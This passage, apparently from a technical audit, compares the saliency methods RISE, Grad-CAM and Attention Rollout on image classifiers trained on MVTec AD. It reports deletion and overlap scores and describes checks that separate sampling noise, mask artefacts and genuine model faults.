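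Changing the fill in the deletion test reordered the model-specific methods. With zero fill, ViT-Tiny's maps ranked first and Swin-Tiny's second. With a blurred copy as the fill, ResNet18+CBAM ranked first, ViT-Tiny third and Swin-Tiny last. The audit attributes this to blurring, which smears a compact cluster of defects without removing it, so the network can still recognise the pattern. A map that marks the cluster precisely therefore gains little in the score. The audit did not repeat the RISE test with blur, so RISE's score of about 0.1 applies only when both the masks and the test use zeros.

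The second part used MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of products and materials with outlines drawn around the defects. The networks, already trained on ImageNet, learned to tell good items from defective ones. These are the deletion scores for photographs of defective items:

| Network | Model-specific method | RISE, 8 by 8 | RISE, 16 by 16 | RISE, 32 by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
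| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |

RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used Grad-CAM, and better only than Attention Rollout. Finer grids improved the scores slightly on ResNet18+CBAM at 32 by 32, but otherwise made them worse or left them about the same.

The audit takes this as evidence that a coarse grid was not the problem, but the test is too weak to show that. The 8 by 8 results cover 200 photographs, and the others cover only 50. The test also used 4,000 masks for every grid, although a 32 by 32 grid has 16 times as many cells as an 8 by 8 grid. By the earlier planning formula, the finer grid would need at least 16 times as many masks to show each cell's contribution as clearly. Noise may therefore have hidden any benefit of finer cells.

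The audit suggests that the networks' earlier training on ImageNet made them respond to masks differently. Another possible cause is that the masks look like damage. A network trained to find flaws may well classify a product with blank patches as defective. On ViT-Tiny with the 16 by 16 grid, the probability of "defective" averaged 98.9% as the deletion test blanked out the whole picture, so removing the real defect barely changed it. If RISE's own masked pictures score equally high, its map will be mostly noise. This can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet18+CBAM's score did fall when the test followed Grad-CAM's order. Masking photographs of good products would test whether masks look like damage, because the probability of "defective" should then rise.

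The audit compared each map with the outline of the defect. RISE's maps overlapped with the defect more than Grad-CAM's did on all three networks (0.16 to 0.21, against 0.10 to 0.14), despite their much worse deletion scores. On ViT-Tiny, RISE's maps overlapped less than Attention Rollout's (0.12 against 0.24). These figures are low partly because the audit counted the highest-scoring half of each map's pixels as highlighted. If a defect covers 5% of the picture, a map that highlights all of it scores only 0.10, and a random map scores about 0.05.

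### Noise, artefact or a real fault in the model

A strange spot on a map can appear because too few masks were used, because the model responds to the masks themselves, or because the model really does rely on the wrong thing. The first RISE example, in which the map for "cow" peaked on a black sheep's fleece, shows how to distinguish these causes.

Sampling noise changes from run to run. If a second set of masks with a new random seed puts the peak somewhere else, the first peak was noise, and more masks or a different keep probability may help. The split-half test detects the same noise without extra runs. Neither check can detect the other two errors, because they repeat across runs just as a correct result does.

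A mask artefact depends on how the masks hide parts of the image, so one test is to remake the map with a different fill and cell shape and see whether the peak stays on the sheep. A second test is to mask photographs that contain neither sheep nor cows. If the score for "cow" rises when dark patches cover an empty field, the rise comes from the masks. The second test matters because the ConvAD experiments showed that different fills can give results that agree but are still misleading.

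If the peak survives all these tests, the map may correctly show that the model has learned the wrong thing. Deletion and insertion can't reveal this, since a faithful map of a bad model scores well on both, and the pointing game may count the map as a failure. A better test is to change only the suspected cue in the original photograph, here by recolouring the fleece white, while keeping everything else natural. The classifier is then run again, ideally on many photographs of black sheep. If the "cow" score falls and the "sheep" score rises, the map was right, and the remedy is to change the model or its training data. If recolouring makes no difference, the model may be responding to the animal's shape or position instead, which similar edits can test.
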